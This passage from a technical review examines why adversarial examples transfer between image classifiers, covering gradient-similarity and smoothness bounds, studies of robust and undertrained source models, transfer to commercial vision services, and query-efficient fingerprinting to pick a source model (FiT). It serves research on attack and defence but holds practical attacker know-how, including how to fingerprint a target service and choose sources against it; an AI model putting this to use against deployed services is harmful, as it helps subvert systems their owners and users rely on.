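Demontis and colleagues measure this risk by training the source repeatedly on different samples of data and taking the variance of its loss at the same image:

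$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(x)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(x)\right]^2,$$

where the averages are over the training sets. Along with the length of the target's gradient and the cosine, this variance is the last of their three factors in transfer.

They tested the three factors on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. Sources and targets were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. They used five types of classifier, each with weak and strong regularisation ("weak" and "strong" in the table). Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training, for example by keeping the weights small. Random forests served only as targets, because they have no gradients. The table gives average cosines between source and target, and the average error of all twelve targets at a perturbation length of 2 (a distortion of about 18 on the 0 to 255 scale).

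| Classifier | Cosine, both weak | Cosine, both strong | Cosine, one of each | Targets' error, weak source | Targets' error, strong source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.32–0.35 | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.35–0.37 | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.27–0.28 | 21% | 43% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 57% | 68% |
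| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 56% | 66% |

The gradients of two weakly regularised linear support vector machines had a cosine similarity of only 0.14, although both models had the same settings and learned to distinguish the same two digits. The difference must come from their training samples.

A simple decomposition fits these numbers well. Suppose every gradient is the sum of a part shared by all models and a private part that depends on the training sample, and that the private parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. If the shared part has $a$ times the length of one model's whole gradient and $b$ times that of another's, their cosine is $ab$. Two models of the first kind have a cosine of $a^2$ and two of the second kind $b^2$, so the mixed cosine should be the square root of the product of $a^2$ and $b^2$. For the linear support vector machines, this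 gives $\sqrt{0.14 \times 0.88} \approx 0.35$. For the other four types it gives 0.36, 0.29, 0.76 and 0.72, all close to the measured values. Under these assumptions, strong regularisation improves a source by shrinking its private part, whatever the target is.

The results also show that local peaks only partly explain poor transfer, because a model with a perfectly smooth loss can still be a poor source. The first three classifiers in the table are linear, so their gradients point in the same direction everywhere and their scores have no misleading peaks. Yet they include the worst sources, and regularisation helped them the most. They were poor sources because their weights varied from one training sample to another.

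Linear classifiers also allow a rough test of the rule that a transfer attack needs $1/\cos\theta$ times the white-box distortion. A white-box attack of length 1 on the weakly regularised linear support vector machine caused an error of 96%. For a weakly regularised source of the same type, the cosine was 0.14, so the rule predicts that a transfer attack needs a length of about 7 to cause the same error. The error was 27% at length 2 and 83% at length 5, so the required length was more than 5. For a strongly regularised source, the cosine was 0.32 and the predicted length is about 3. The error was 80% at length 2 and 100% at length 5, so the required length was between 2 and 5. Both results are consistent with the rule, but neither gives the exact length.

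### Correlations on digits, Android malware and faces

Demontis and colleagues examined the length of the target's gradient by comparing the weakly and strongly regularised versions of each classifier. In all five types, the strongly regularised version had shorter gradients and white-box attacks did less damage to it. For the linear support vector machine, the error under perturbations of length 1 was 96% with weak regularisation and 19% with strong regularisation. Gradient length did not reliably predict vulnerability across different types of classifier. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. One reason may be that doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles its gradient without changing any of its decisions.

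As expected, classifiers whose loss had lower variance were better sources, and adversarial examples from the strongly regularised version of each classifier type transferred significantly better than those from the weakly regularised one. The evidence for both factors consists of plots and significance tests.

The table gives correlation coefficients, computed over all pairs of source and target, between the cosine and two other quantities. The first is the similarity between the perturbation made on the source and the one made on the target. The second is the target's error under the transfer attack divided by its error under the white-box attack. This ratio is closer to the quantity the formula predicts.

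| Experiment | Correlation with similarity of perturbations | Correlation with error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, altered test images | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Android malware, altered apps | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Digits, altered training data | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Faces, altered training data | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the ten sources are linear, and the best perturbation for a linear classifier follows the gradient, apart from the limits on pixel values. The correlation of 0.91 with the error ratio is better evidence, but it comes from pairings of the same ten classifiers, so the pairs are not independent.

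In the malware experiment, each app was a list of 5,000 features, each present or absent, and the attacker could add at most 30. The weaker correlation makes sense because a cosine over all 5,000 features is a poor measure of how similarly the two models treat the few that the attacker changes. Transfer depends more on whether the target also gives those few features a large weight.

The face experiment is at most indirect evidence about adversarial examples because it tests a different attack, poisoning. In poisoning, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the resulting classifier makes more mistakes. The same derivation applies, with the retrained classifier's loss on ordinary images replacing the loss on an altered image. The correlations were much weaker, and on faces there was no significant difference between weakly and strongly regularised sources. Demontis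 and colleagues suspect that their training sets of 300 faces were too small.

Random forests show that transfer does not always require similar gradients. Perturbations of length 1 from every source raised the forests' error on digits to between 43% and 54%, about as bad as guessing. The trees often tested whether a normally black pixel was very slightly brighter than black. An attack that changes nearly every pixel changes the result of such a test regardless of the attack's direction, so random noise might have done similar damage.

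*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a higher correlation between the cosine and the rate of transfer, 0.990 to 0.997. It compares arrangements of a defence around LeNet, a small early convolutional network. Every comparison included the same arrangement, however, so the result may not extend to networks with different designs.

### A lower bound on transfer

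A correlation cannot guarantee that an attack will transfer. Yang and colleagues proved a bound that does, under certain conditions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adapted it to study source models. Here "transfer" means that both models label the original image correctly and the altered image wrongly. For untargeted attacks, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_s + \gamma_t) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) - c_s(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_t} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_t}\sqrt{2 - 2S}.$$

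The terms are as follows:

- $1-\alpha$ is the probability that the attack fools the source.
- $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_t$ are the error rates of the source and the target on unaltered images.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest Euclidean length allowed for the perturbation.
- $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients on any image in the data.
- $c_s$ and $c_t$ are distances along the source's and the target's gradients.

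To define these distances, let $m(x)$ be the loss of the altered image for the most plausible wrong label, minus the loss of the original image for the correct label. Let $\sigma$ be the model's largest curvature, that is, the fastest rate at which its gradient changes as the image moves. Then

$$c_s = \min_x \frac{m_s(x) - \sigma_s \varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert g_s(x) \rVert}, \qquad c_t = \max_x \frac{m_t(x) + \sigma_t \varepsilon^2/2}{\lVert g_t(x) \rVert}.$$

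A perturbation that fools the source must move the input at least $c_s$ along the source's gradient, and any perturbation that moves it at least $c_t$ along the target's gradient fools the target. A smoother source has a smaller $\sigma_s$, which raises both $c_s$ and the bound.

The square root, $\sqrt{2-2S}$, is the distance between the unit vectors along the source's and target's gradients. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ that moves $c_s$ along the source's gradient therefore moves at least $c_s - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ along the target's.

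Suppose the attack always fools the source and neither model errs on ordinary images, so that $\alpha$, $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_t$ are all 0. The bound is then above 0 only if

$$c_s - c_t > \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}.$$

A perturbation cannot move further in any direction than its own length, so $c_s$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If $c_t$ is not negative, the bound can be positive only when the square root is below 1. This requires $S$ to exceed 0.5, so the two gradients must be less than 60° apart on every image. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $c_s = 0.9$, $c_t = 0.1$ and $S = 0.88$, the bound guarantees transfer with a probability of at least 34%. If $S$ falls to 0.5, the bound is $-0.22$ and guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for networks with nearly perpendicular gradients, such as those of Liu and colleagues.

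Even when the bound is positive, it is too low. In the ideal case just described, a positive bound implies that every perturbation moves more than $c_t$ along the target's gradient, so transfer is certain. The bound gives only 34% in the example because its proof replaces how far each perturbation moves along that gradient with an average, then applies a general inequality about averages.

Zhang and colleagues also weakened the guarantee by replacing Yang and colleagues' $\beta$ with the curvature at the images in the data. The error of a linear approximation depends on the curvature along the whole path to the altered image, which could be greater than the curvature at the original image. The advantage of their measure, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is that researchers can estimate it. They compare the smoothness of different sources by averaging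 it over a sample of images.

Both teams use the bound mainly to argue that similar gradients and smoothness favour transfer. But a lower bound that rises with the cosine doesn't prove that transfer itself does. Yang and colleagues therefore added an upper bound, for targeted attacks:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

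Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either model has for the attacker's chosen label on an unaltered image, $B$ is the maximum length of either gradient, and $\bar S$ is the largest cosine between the two gradients on any image. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive, and is informative only if the result is below 1.

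The square root in this formula equals $\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta/2$ is the angle between each gradient and the direction halfway between them. If the gradients change from parallel to perpendicular, the expression in brackets falls only from 2 to 1.71, so making gradients dissimilar tightens this bound only a little. This reflects a real weakness, because an attacker who knows two models with perpendicular gradients can still step halfway between the gradients and get 71% of the full effect on each model.

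Smoothness raises the lower bound, which suggests more transfer, and reduces the upper bound, which suggests less. These effects are compatible because a smooth model's gradient at the original image predicts how the loss changes further away. Two smooth models should therefore share adversarial examples if their gradients are similar, but not if they are dissimilar.

### Training models to have dissimilar gradients

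If gradient similarity causes transfer, training models to have dissimilar gradients should reduce transfer. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) describes an experiment that penalized the cosine similarity between two models' gradients during training, with the aim that an example that fools one model would not fool the other. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is a significant cause of transfer.

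Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion with ensembles, groups of networks that predict jointly. Their method, TRS, adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between each pair of members' gradients. Without the absolute value, training would favour opposite gradients, and the members' predictions would conflict. The second is the length of the members' gradients at the point near each training image where they are longest, which should make the loss smoother throughout that neighbourhood.

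They also trained ensembles with the cosine penalty alone, and with the cosine penalty plus a penalty on gradient length at the training images only. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy under white-box attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the max-norm budget is 0.1 for handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, it is 0.02 for the one-step attack and 0.01 for PGD.

| Penalties during training | Digits, one step | Digits, PGD | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, PGD |
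|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 66.2% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine, gradient length at the image | 91.2% | 73.4% | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| Cosine, gradient length nearby (TRS) | 95.6% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 50.5% |

The ensembles trained with the cosine penalty alone resisted one-step attacks fairly well but failed completely against PGD, even with half the budget on CIFAR-10. We would expect this if their gradients were perpendicular at the original image but not a short distance away, because PGD computes a new gradient after every step and can exploit the change.

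These accuracies do not measure transfer between members, because a white-box attacker can use the gradients of all members at once. Suppose three members have perpendicular gradients of equal length. A step at equal angles to all three has 58% of the effect on each member that a step of the same size along that member's own gradient would have, so the attacker needs only about 1.7 times the distortion needed to fool one member. Even perpendicular gradients would therefore give an ensemble little protection against this attacker.

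Yang and colleagues also attacked each member separately and tried the resulting examples on the others. Individual members were still vulnerable, but examples transferred much less between members of TRS ensembles than between members of most other ensembles. GAL, an earlier method that also penalises the cosine between gradients but does not encourage smoothness, did not achieve low transfer. This supports the prediction that dissimilar gradients reduce transfer only when the loss is also smooth. DVERGE, which trains members to use different non-robust features, also achieved low transfer. This suggests that changing the patterns models rely on can work as well as controlling their gradients directly.

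The smoothness penalty also shortens each member's gradients, which by the first-order formula makes each member harder to fool along any direction. With a fixed perturbation budget, transfer attacks would therefore succeed less often even if the members' adversarial directions were as similar as before. To separate the two effects, one could measure the smallest distortion that fools each member along another member's direction, and divide it by the white-box distortion of the member being fooled. This ratio should rise if TRS makes the directions less useful against other members, and stay about the same if it only makes the members more robust.

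*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes improving a source model by training it to agree more closely with other models. This should make its gradients more similar to theirs, but it also made them smaller on ordinary images, on images with random noise and, most of all, on images altered by PGD. The loss around the adversarial examples became flatter too. An improvement in transfer could therefore come from greater similarity, greater smoothness or both.

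## Which properties of a source model predict good transfer

An attacker can measure how smooth a source model's loss is, but not how similar its gradients are to those of a target they cannot inspect, so they have to judge the source by properties they can observe, such as its architecture, robustness, accuracy and training.

### Architecture

In the 48-model matrix of Maho and colleagues, the highest scores are mostly between networks of the same family. Scores approach 0.7 for the MobileNetV2 and ReXNet families of small convolutional networks, while the best unrelated source for each image scores 0.52 on average.

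There are clear exceptions. EfficientNet-B0 is a better source than MixNet-medium for attacking MixNet-large, although the two MixNets differ mainly in size. ConViT transfers exceptionally well to Twins, another transformer with a very different design. The first exception may be less surprising than it looks, because family names are only a rough guide to what networks have in common, and EfficientNet and MixNet use much the same building blocks.

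Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, attacked ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of about 13. Examples from a fully trained MobileNetV2 reduced another MobileNetV2's accuracy to 4.6%, but four networks with other architectures kept accuracies of 21% to 34%. Examples from ResNet-18, SENet-18 and GoogLeNet also reduced accuracy most on networks with the same architecture, though GoogLeNet's examples were only slightly more effective on another GoogLeNet (18.1% accuracy) than on ResNet-18 (19.6%).

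*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports a sharper exception. Targeted adversarial examples made on a standard ResNet-50 caused DenseNet-121 to give the chosen label on 77.9% of images, but caused ResNet50V2, a revision of ResNet-50, to do so on only 15.3%.

Networks in the same family often share a training recipe as well as a design, and these comparisons don't separate the effects of the two. Zhang and colleagues suspect that vision transformers are often poor sources because of how people usually train them. Architecture helps an attacker predict transfer only if the attacker knows or can guess the target's architecture.

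### Slightly robust sources

Springer and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, from none to training against perturbations of Euclidean length 5. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming each at its own chosen wrong label, with a perturbation budget of 16. The attack ran for 300 steps and combined random image changes, blurred gradients and momentum.

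The table shows the share of images to which the target assigned the chosen label. It compares two losses, cross-entropy and the "logit loss", which directly raises the network's score for the chosen label. The first column converts the training limit into distortion on the 0 to 255 scale, assuming 224 by 224 pixel images. CLIP is a network trained to match images with written descriptions.

| Training limit: length (distortion) | Eight convolutional targets, logit loss | Eight convolutional targets, cross-entropy | Vision transformer, logit loss | CLIP, logit loss |
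|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard source) | 43.2% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 (0.07) | 72.6% | 53.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 (0.66) | 57.4% | 61.2% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A limit of 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the distortion a white-box attack needs against CoatLite-small, so the source has learned to resist only very small perturbations. Training with this limit still greatly improved transfer to every target. With the logit loss, success against convolutional targets peaked near this limit and fell at higher ones. The best limit for transformers was higher.

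When the attack used cross-entropy, the source trained at a limit of 1 did better on average than the one trained at 0.1, so the best amount of robustness depends on the attack as well as the target. One likely reason is that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks once the source is confident of the chosen label, and a robust source takes longer to become confident.

Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features that networks use. As in their other study, they matched images to one another in a source's last internal layer, then compared the target's internal responses to each pair. With VGG-16 as the target, the cosine similarity between these responses was 0.33 for a standard source, 0.53 for a source trained at 0.1, and 0.33 for one trained at 5. They conclude that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested. They suspect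 that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that standard networks rely on.

The test shows that transfer rises and falls inside the target as well as in its output. It doesn't establish that shared features are the cause, since an attack on a smoother source might transfer better at both levels. All the sources were ResNet-50s, so the best limit could differ for other architectures.

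### Smoothness against gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall by two effects that work against each other. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each image. This worst loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest increase that a perturbation can cause. If the gradient at the image is zero, the increase depends on the curvature $\sigma$:

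$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta) - \text{loss}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\varepsilon^2.$$

Training therefore penalises curvature, and doubling $\varepsilon$ quadruples the penalty. Real gradients are not exactly zero, so training also penalises their length.

In their measurements, small values of $\varepsilon$ made the loss much smoother, and larger values made it hardly any smoother. Gradient similarity to standard targets fell gradually as $\varepsilon$ grew. Transfer would therefore improve until the drop in similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness, and then worsen. The best $\varepsilon$ varied with the data set and the attack's budget.

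They attribute the loss of similarity to training on adversarial examples, which differ from ordinary images and so shift the distribution the network learns from. To test this, they shifted the data in four other ways. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, and Cutout blanks out random regions. Label smoothing moves some of the correct label's probability to the other labels.

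They also tried four penalties that smooth the loss without changing the data. Two act on gradients with respect to the image, one on the gradient of the loss and the other on the gradients of the network's scores. The other two act on the network's weights. One penalises the loss gradient with respect to the weights, and the other, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

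The table gives the average success rates of PGD with a budget of 4 against four standard targets. The sources were ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training of the source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 11% |
| Mixup, strongest setting | 19% | 6% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 13% | 5% |
| Cutout, strongest setting | 38% | 10% |
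| Label smoothing, strongest setting | 33% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 17% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient (image) | 60% | 23% |
| Penalty on the score gradients (image) | 74% | 26% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient (weights) | 59% | 13% |
| SAM | 76% | 20% |
| SAM and penalty on the score gradients | 81% | 33% |

Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing all reduced gradient similarity considerably and made transfer worse. Cutout, which does not change the labels, reduced similarity the least, and at its lightest setting it barely affected transfer. Label smoothing is the most informative case because it made the loss smoother but still worsened transfer, so smoothness alone is not enough to make a good source model.

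Results with SAM support the same conclusion. SAM smoothed the loss less than either of the two penalties on image gradients, yet it produced better source models than both on CIFAR-10, though worse ones on ImageNette. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM networks had gradients more similar to those of other networks, which would explain the CIFAR-10 result. The best sources overall combined SAM with a penalty on image gradients.

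Smoothness and gradient similarity explain the results better than they predict them. An attacker who measured only smoothness would have ranked the sources wrongly on CIFAR-10, and an attacker cannot measure similarity to an unknown target. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it from networks of the source's own architecture, because angles between gradients obey the triangle inequality. This is a weak constraint when the angles are large. If a source's gradient is 60° from that of a reference network, and the reference is 80° from the target, the angle between source and target can be anything from 20° to 140°. However, Zhang and colleagues report that measurements across architectures agreed with the estimates.

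Accuracy is not a good guide either. The augmentations that gave the most accurate networks gave the worst sources.

### Why recent studies of robust sources disagree

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) concludes that robust sources transfer better. Fenaux and colleagues (November 2025) conclude that the source should be defended if the target is and undefended if it isn't, and that how robust a defended source is hardly matters. Wang and colleagues (July 2026) find that robust networks share weaknesses with one another even when their architectures differ. The studies used different budgets, targets and measures.

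| Study | Attack budget | Targets | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 (CIFAR-10), 4 (ImageNet) | 78 CIFAR-10 and 85 ImageNet models | Error rate, compared with the rate on unaltered images |
| December 2025 | 16 | 16 ImageNet models, half of them robust | Accuracy on randomly chosen images |
| July 2026 | Mainly 4 | Four standard and four robust ImageNet models | Success rate on images that every model classifies correctly |

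The two studies' results agree for robust targets, where attacks from robust sources transfer better than attacks from standard ones. In *Defense That Attacks*, robust targets kept an average accuracy of 48.1% against attacks from standard sources, but only 13.2% against attacks from robust ones. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, attacks from undefended sources raised the average error rate of defended targets from 12.3% to 14.8%, while attacks from a defended source of median robustness raised it to 21.3%.

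Wang and colleagues' results for a robust ResNet-50 give the clearest comparison because the target stays the same. PGD examples made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled it on 0.4% of images, while those made on three robust models, a ConvNeXt, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer, fooled it on 6.8%, 7.4% and 7.0%. Sharing the target's robustness mattered more than sharing its architecture. However, all the rates were low, and 0.4% is only two of the 500 images.

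The evidence is weaker for the claim that robust sources transfer badly to standard targets of the same architecture. PGD from a robust ResNet-50 fooled a standard one on 5.6% of images, almost the same as the 5.8% average between robust networks of different architectures. Only the normalised success rates differ much, at 0.06 for the standard target and about 0.18 on average for the robust ones. PGD from a standard ResNet-50 fooled standard networks of other architectures on only 2.8% of images, so these tests do not show that a standard source would have done better.

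The studies disagree about whether robust or standard sources transfer better to standard targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, robust sources were more effective, reducing the accuracy of standard targets to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for standard sources. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, undefended sources were more effective, raising the average error rate of undefended targets from 6.0% to 77.4%, while the best of three defended sources raised it to only 28.2%.

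The larger budget in *Defense That Attacks* is still the most plausible reason, and Wang and colleagues' results support it. Even at a budget of 16, PGD from a standard ResNet-50 fooled other standard networks on only 6.2% of images, compared with 78.5% from a robust Swin-B. The comparison is rough because the robust source in the test at a budget of 4 was a ResNet-50, but robust sources seem to gain much more from a large budget. A smoother loss could explain this, since the gradient would stay useful over a longer distance. Standard sources may therefore be better at small distortions and robust ones at large distortions.

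The accuracies in *Defense That Attacks* include images that the targets misclassify even without an attack. Its adversarially trained DenseNet-121, for instance, got only 63.5% of unaltered photographs right. Comparing two sources on the same targets is still fair, because the same errors are included for both. But robust targets make more errors than standard ones to begin with, so the accuracy of 13.2% does not show that they are more vulnerable.

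Fenaux and colleagues based their conclusion about the degree of robustness on ten sources, one from each tenth of a ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. Depending on the attack, the correlation between a source's robustness and its transfer to other defended models ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With ten sources, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. A correlation would also fail to show if transfer first rose with robustness and then fell.

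None of the three studies tested slightly robust sources in Springer and colleagues' sense. *Defense That Attacks* trained its robust networks with a max-norm budget of 2. That budget allows a distortion of up to 2, about 30 times the limit that worked best against convolutional targets with the logit loss. The defended models in the other two studies come mostly from RobustBench, a public collection that tests models at budgets of 4 or 8, so those models were probably trained against even larger perturbations. These results therefore don't contradict the finding that a little robustness helps.

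A source's robustness can also change. LGV, one of the attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested, continues to train the source at a high learning rate before attacking it. With the most robust CIFAR-10 source, LGV raised the error rate of undefended targets to 95.5%, while no other attack raised it above 33% with any defended source. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes much of the source's robustness.

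### Undertrained sources

Stopping training early can also improve a source. Miller and Vosoughi saved copies of their networks throughout training and attacked each copy. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached their lowest validation loss after 80 to 89 passes through the training data, but ResNet-18 was the best source after roughly 20 to 40. Adversarial examples made on these early copies transferred well to targets at almost every stage of training.

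With I-FGSM, examples from the fully trained ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of another ResNet-18 to 22.4% and of GoogLeNet to 35.4%. Examples from the best early copy reduced them to 2.2% and 5.6%. The early copy's examples also transferred better with the other attacks tested, including one designed to improve transfer by strengthening the perturbation's effect on an internal layer.

Early stopping helped less on ImageNet, and it did not help every source architecture. Averaged over five targets, accuracy under attack fell from 21.3% to 14.3% when GoogLeNet was the source, and from 13.0% to 9.4% with ResNet-18. With MobileNetV2, it rose slightly, from 22.1% to 22.4%.

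Miller and Vosoughi attribute the gains from early stopping to a less curved loss with fewer local peaks, and to gradients more similar to those of other networks. If they are right, early stopping improves both, much as strong regularisation did in the experiments of Demontis and colleagues. Their explanation also fits BenShmuel's observation that adversarial directions can align within the first few training steps. Later training may add details specific to one network.

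The comparison slightly favours early copies because it uses the best of many. But the best stage was the same for all targets with every attack except one, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other networks they hold, without querying the target.

### Commercial systems

These predictors may work less well against real services. Mao and colleagues (2022) ran a large-scale study of transfer attacks on commercial vision systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study concluded that a source's properties interact chaotically and that trial and error is the only effective way to find a good source. Mao and colleagues also found no strong correlation between transfer and either adversarial training or data augmentation.

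This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results for adversarial training, since an effect that rises and then falls can produce a correlation near zero. Their results for data augmentation are harder to reconcile, because strong augmentation consistently made their sources worse. One possible reason is that an attacker does not know how a commercial service trained its model. The service might have used the same augmentations, and its training photographs and labels might differ from the source's.

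Zhang and colleagues report that source models trained with both SAM and a penalty on image gradients also worked well against three commercial services. So some improvements to a source carry over to targets outside the laboratory, even if no single property ranks sources reliably.

### What an attacker can know before any query

An attacker with a collection of networks can test each candidate source on all the others. This would separate generally good sources, such as PiT-small-dist, from bad ones, such as DPN68b. The attacker can use the same test to choose the stage of training or the amount of adversarial training. The results are useful only as far as the real target resembles the networks in the collection.

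An attacker also has to guess whether the target is robust. Fenaux and colleagues' results allow us to calculate how confident the attacker should be before choosing a robust source. On ImageNet with a budget of 4, VNI-FGSM, an attack designed for transfer, produced these error rates:

| Source | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended, median robustness | 34.8% | 36.4% |

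If the target is defended with probability $p$, the two sources do equally well on average when

$$58.2(1-p) + 30.0p = 34.8(1-p) + 36.4p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.78$. The defended source is the better choice only if the attacker is at least 78% sure that the target is defended. The reason for this high threshold is that a wrong guess costs 23 points against an undefended target but only 6 against a defended one. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, the threshold is about 80%.

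This calculation leaves out slightly robust sources, which may be a better choice when the target's status is unknown. Even a well-chosen source will not be the best one for every image, so the attacker needs to query the target to find out which source suits a particular image.

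## Choosing one source model with few queries to the target

To pick a source for each image, Maho and colleagues propose a score called FiT, which multiplies two quantities:

$$\text{FiT}(s,t,x) = \text{similarity}(s,t)\times\text{quality}(s,x).$$

The similarity compares the outputs of source $s$ and target $t$ on about 200 ordinary photographs, so it is the same for every image attacked. The quality measures how well the perturbation crafted on $s$ for image $x$ fools the attacker's other models, so it doesn't depend on the target and takes no queries to it. The attacker computes the score for every source they hold, takes the perturbation from the source with the highest score, and sets its length with a line search on the target.

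### Fingerprinting a model with ordinary photographs

The similarity comes from model fingerprinting, which uses a service's answers to identify the model it runs. Owners of expensive networks use it to check whether someone has copied theirs. Most fingerprinting methods submit adversarial examples that lie close to the suspected network's decision boundary. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) instead submit unaltered photographs, which need no crafting and which a service has little reason to reject. They also point out that an attacker could use the technique to learn about a target.

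If the target is one of the networks the attacker holds, the attacker can identify it with a few queries. They record how all the candidates label a large collection of photographs. They then submit to the target a photograph on which the candidates disagree, discard every candidate whose answer differs from the target's, and repeat. With 35 networks and 1,046 modified copies of them, this took at most five queries, although a few pairs of copies gave identical answers and could not be told apart. Once the attacker has identified the target, they can run a white-box attack on their own copy and no longer need a transfer attack.

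For a target that is not in the collection, the comparison has to be statistical. For each photograph, the attacker records only whether a model gives the correct label. Let $A$ be this record for the source and $B$ the record for the target. The similarity is their mutual information, divided by the smaller of their entropies:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{I(A,B)}{\min(H(A),H(B))}, \qquad I(A,B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

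Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of photographs with result $a$ on the source and $b$ on the target. The entropy $H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$ measures how unpredictable a record is. It is 1 for a model that is right half the time and 0 for one that is always right. The mutual information is how much this unpredictability falls once we know the other model's record. The similarity is therefore 0 if the two models make mistakes independently and 1 if they make them on exactly the same photographs.

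The table gives the similarity for two models that each label 100 of 200 photographs correctly.

| Photographs on which both are right or both are wrong | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.007 |
| 120 | 0.03 |
| 160 | 0.28 |
| 180 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 1 |

The choice of photographs affects how well models can be told apart. Every model gets very easy photographs right, so these don't help, and on very hard ones the answers are close to random. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer tested how often their method recognises a modified copy of a known network when it wrongly flags 5% of unrelated networks. It recognised 79.4% of copies with 100 randomly chosen photographs, and 95.2% with photographs on which the known networks disagree most. IP-Guard, an earlier method that uses adversarial examples, recognised 66.9% with the same number of queries.

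The method fails for targets that are almost never wrong, because their records contain too little variation. The attacker also cannot use the 100 photographs from the transfer experiment as fingerprints, because all 48 networks label them correctly.

### The quality of a perturbation

For image $x$, the attacker crafts a perturbation on each source $s$. They then measure the distortion $d_{s,\sigma}$ that this perturbation needs to fool each model $\sigma$ among the $m$ models they hold. A perturbation that fools many models at a low distortion will probably fool one more. Maho and colleagues turn these distortions into a single number in two ways, which we can call the inverse quality and the relative quality:

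$$\text{inverse quality} = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_\sigma d_{s,\sigma}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{relative quality} = \frac{\sum_\sigma \left(d_{s,\sigma} - d^{\,\mathrm{bb}}_\sigma\right)}{\sum_\sigma \left(d^{\,\mathrm{wb}}_\sigma - d^{\,\mathrm{bb}}_\sigma\right)}.$$

The relative quality has the same form as the transferability score, but it covers one image and many models instead of one target and many images.

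By themselves, the two versions should always select the same source. For a given image, the black-box and white-box sums don't depend on the source, so both versions rank the sources by mean distortion. The published results for the two still differ slightly, perhaps because the calculation leaves out the source itself, which would make the set of models slightly different for each source.

### A choice among three sources

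Suppose an attacker has three models, A, B and C, and tests the perturbation made on each one against the other two. A white-box attack needs a distortion of 0.2 on every model and a black-box attack needs 10.

| Source | Distortion on the other two | Mean | Similarity to target | Inverse quality | FiT, inverse | Relative quality | FiT, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 10 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.125 | **0.038** | 0.20 | 0.06 |
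| B | 4 and 6 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.51 | **0.08** |
| C | 14 and 18 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.063 | 0.025 | −0.61 | −0.24 |

Choosing by similarity alone would select C, although C's perturbation works badly on the other two models, and choosing by quality alone would select B. With the inverse quality, FiT selects A, because A is twice as similar to the target as B and A's mean distortion is only 1.6 times as large. With the relative quality, FiT selects B, because B's quality is 2.5 times A's.

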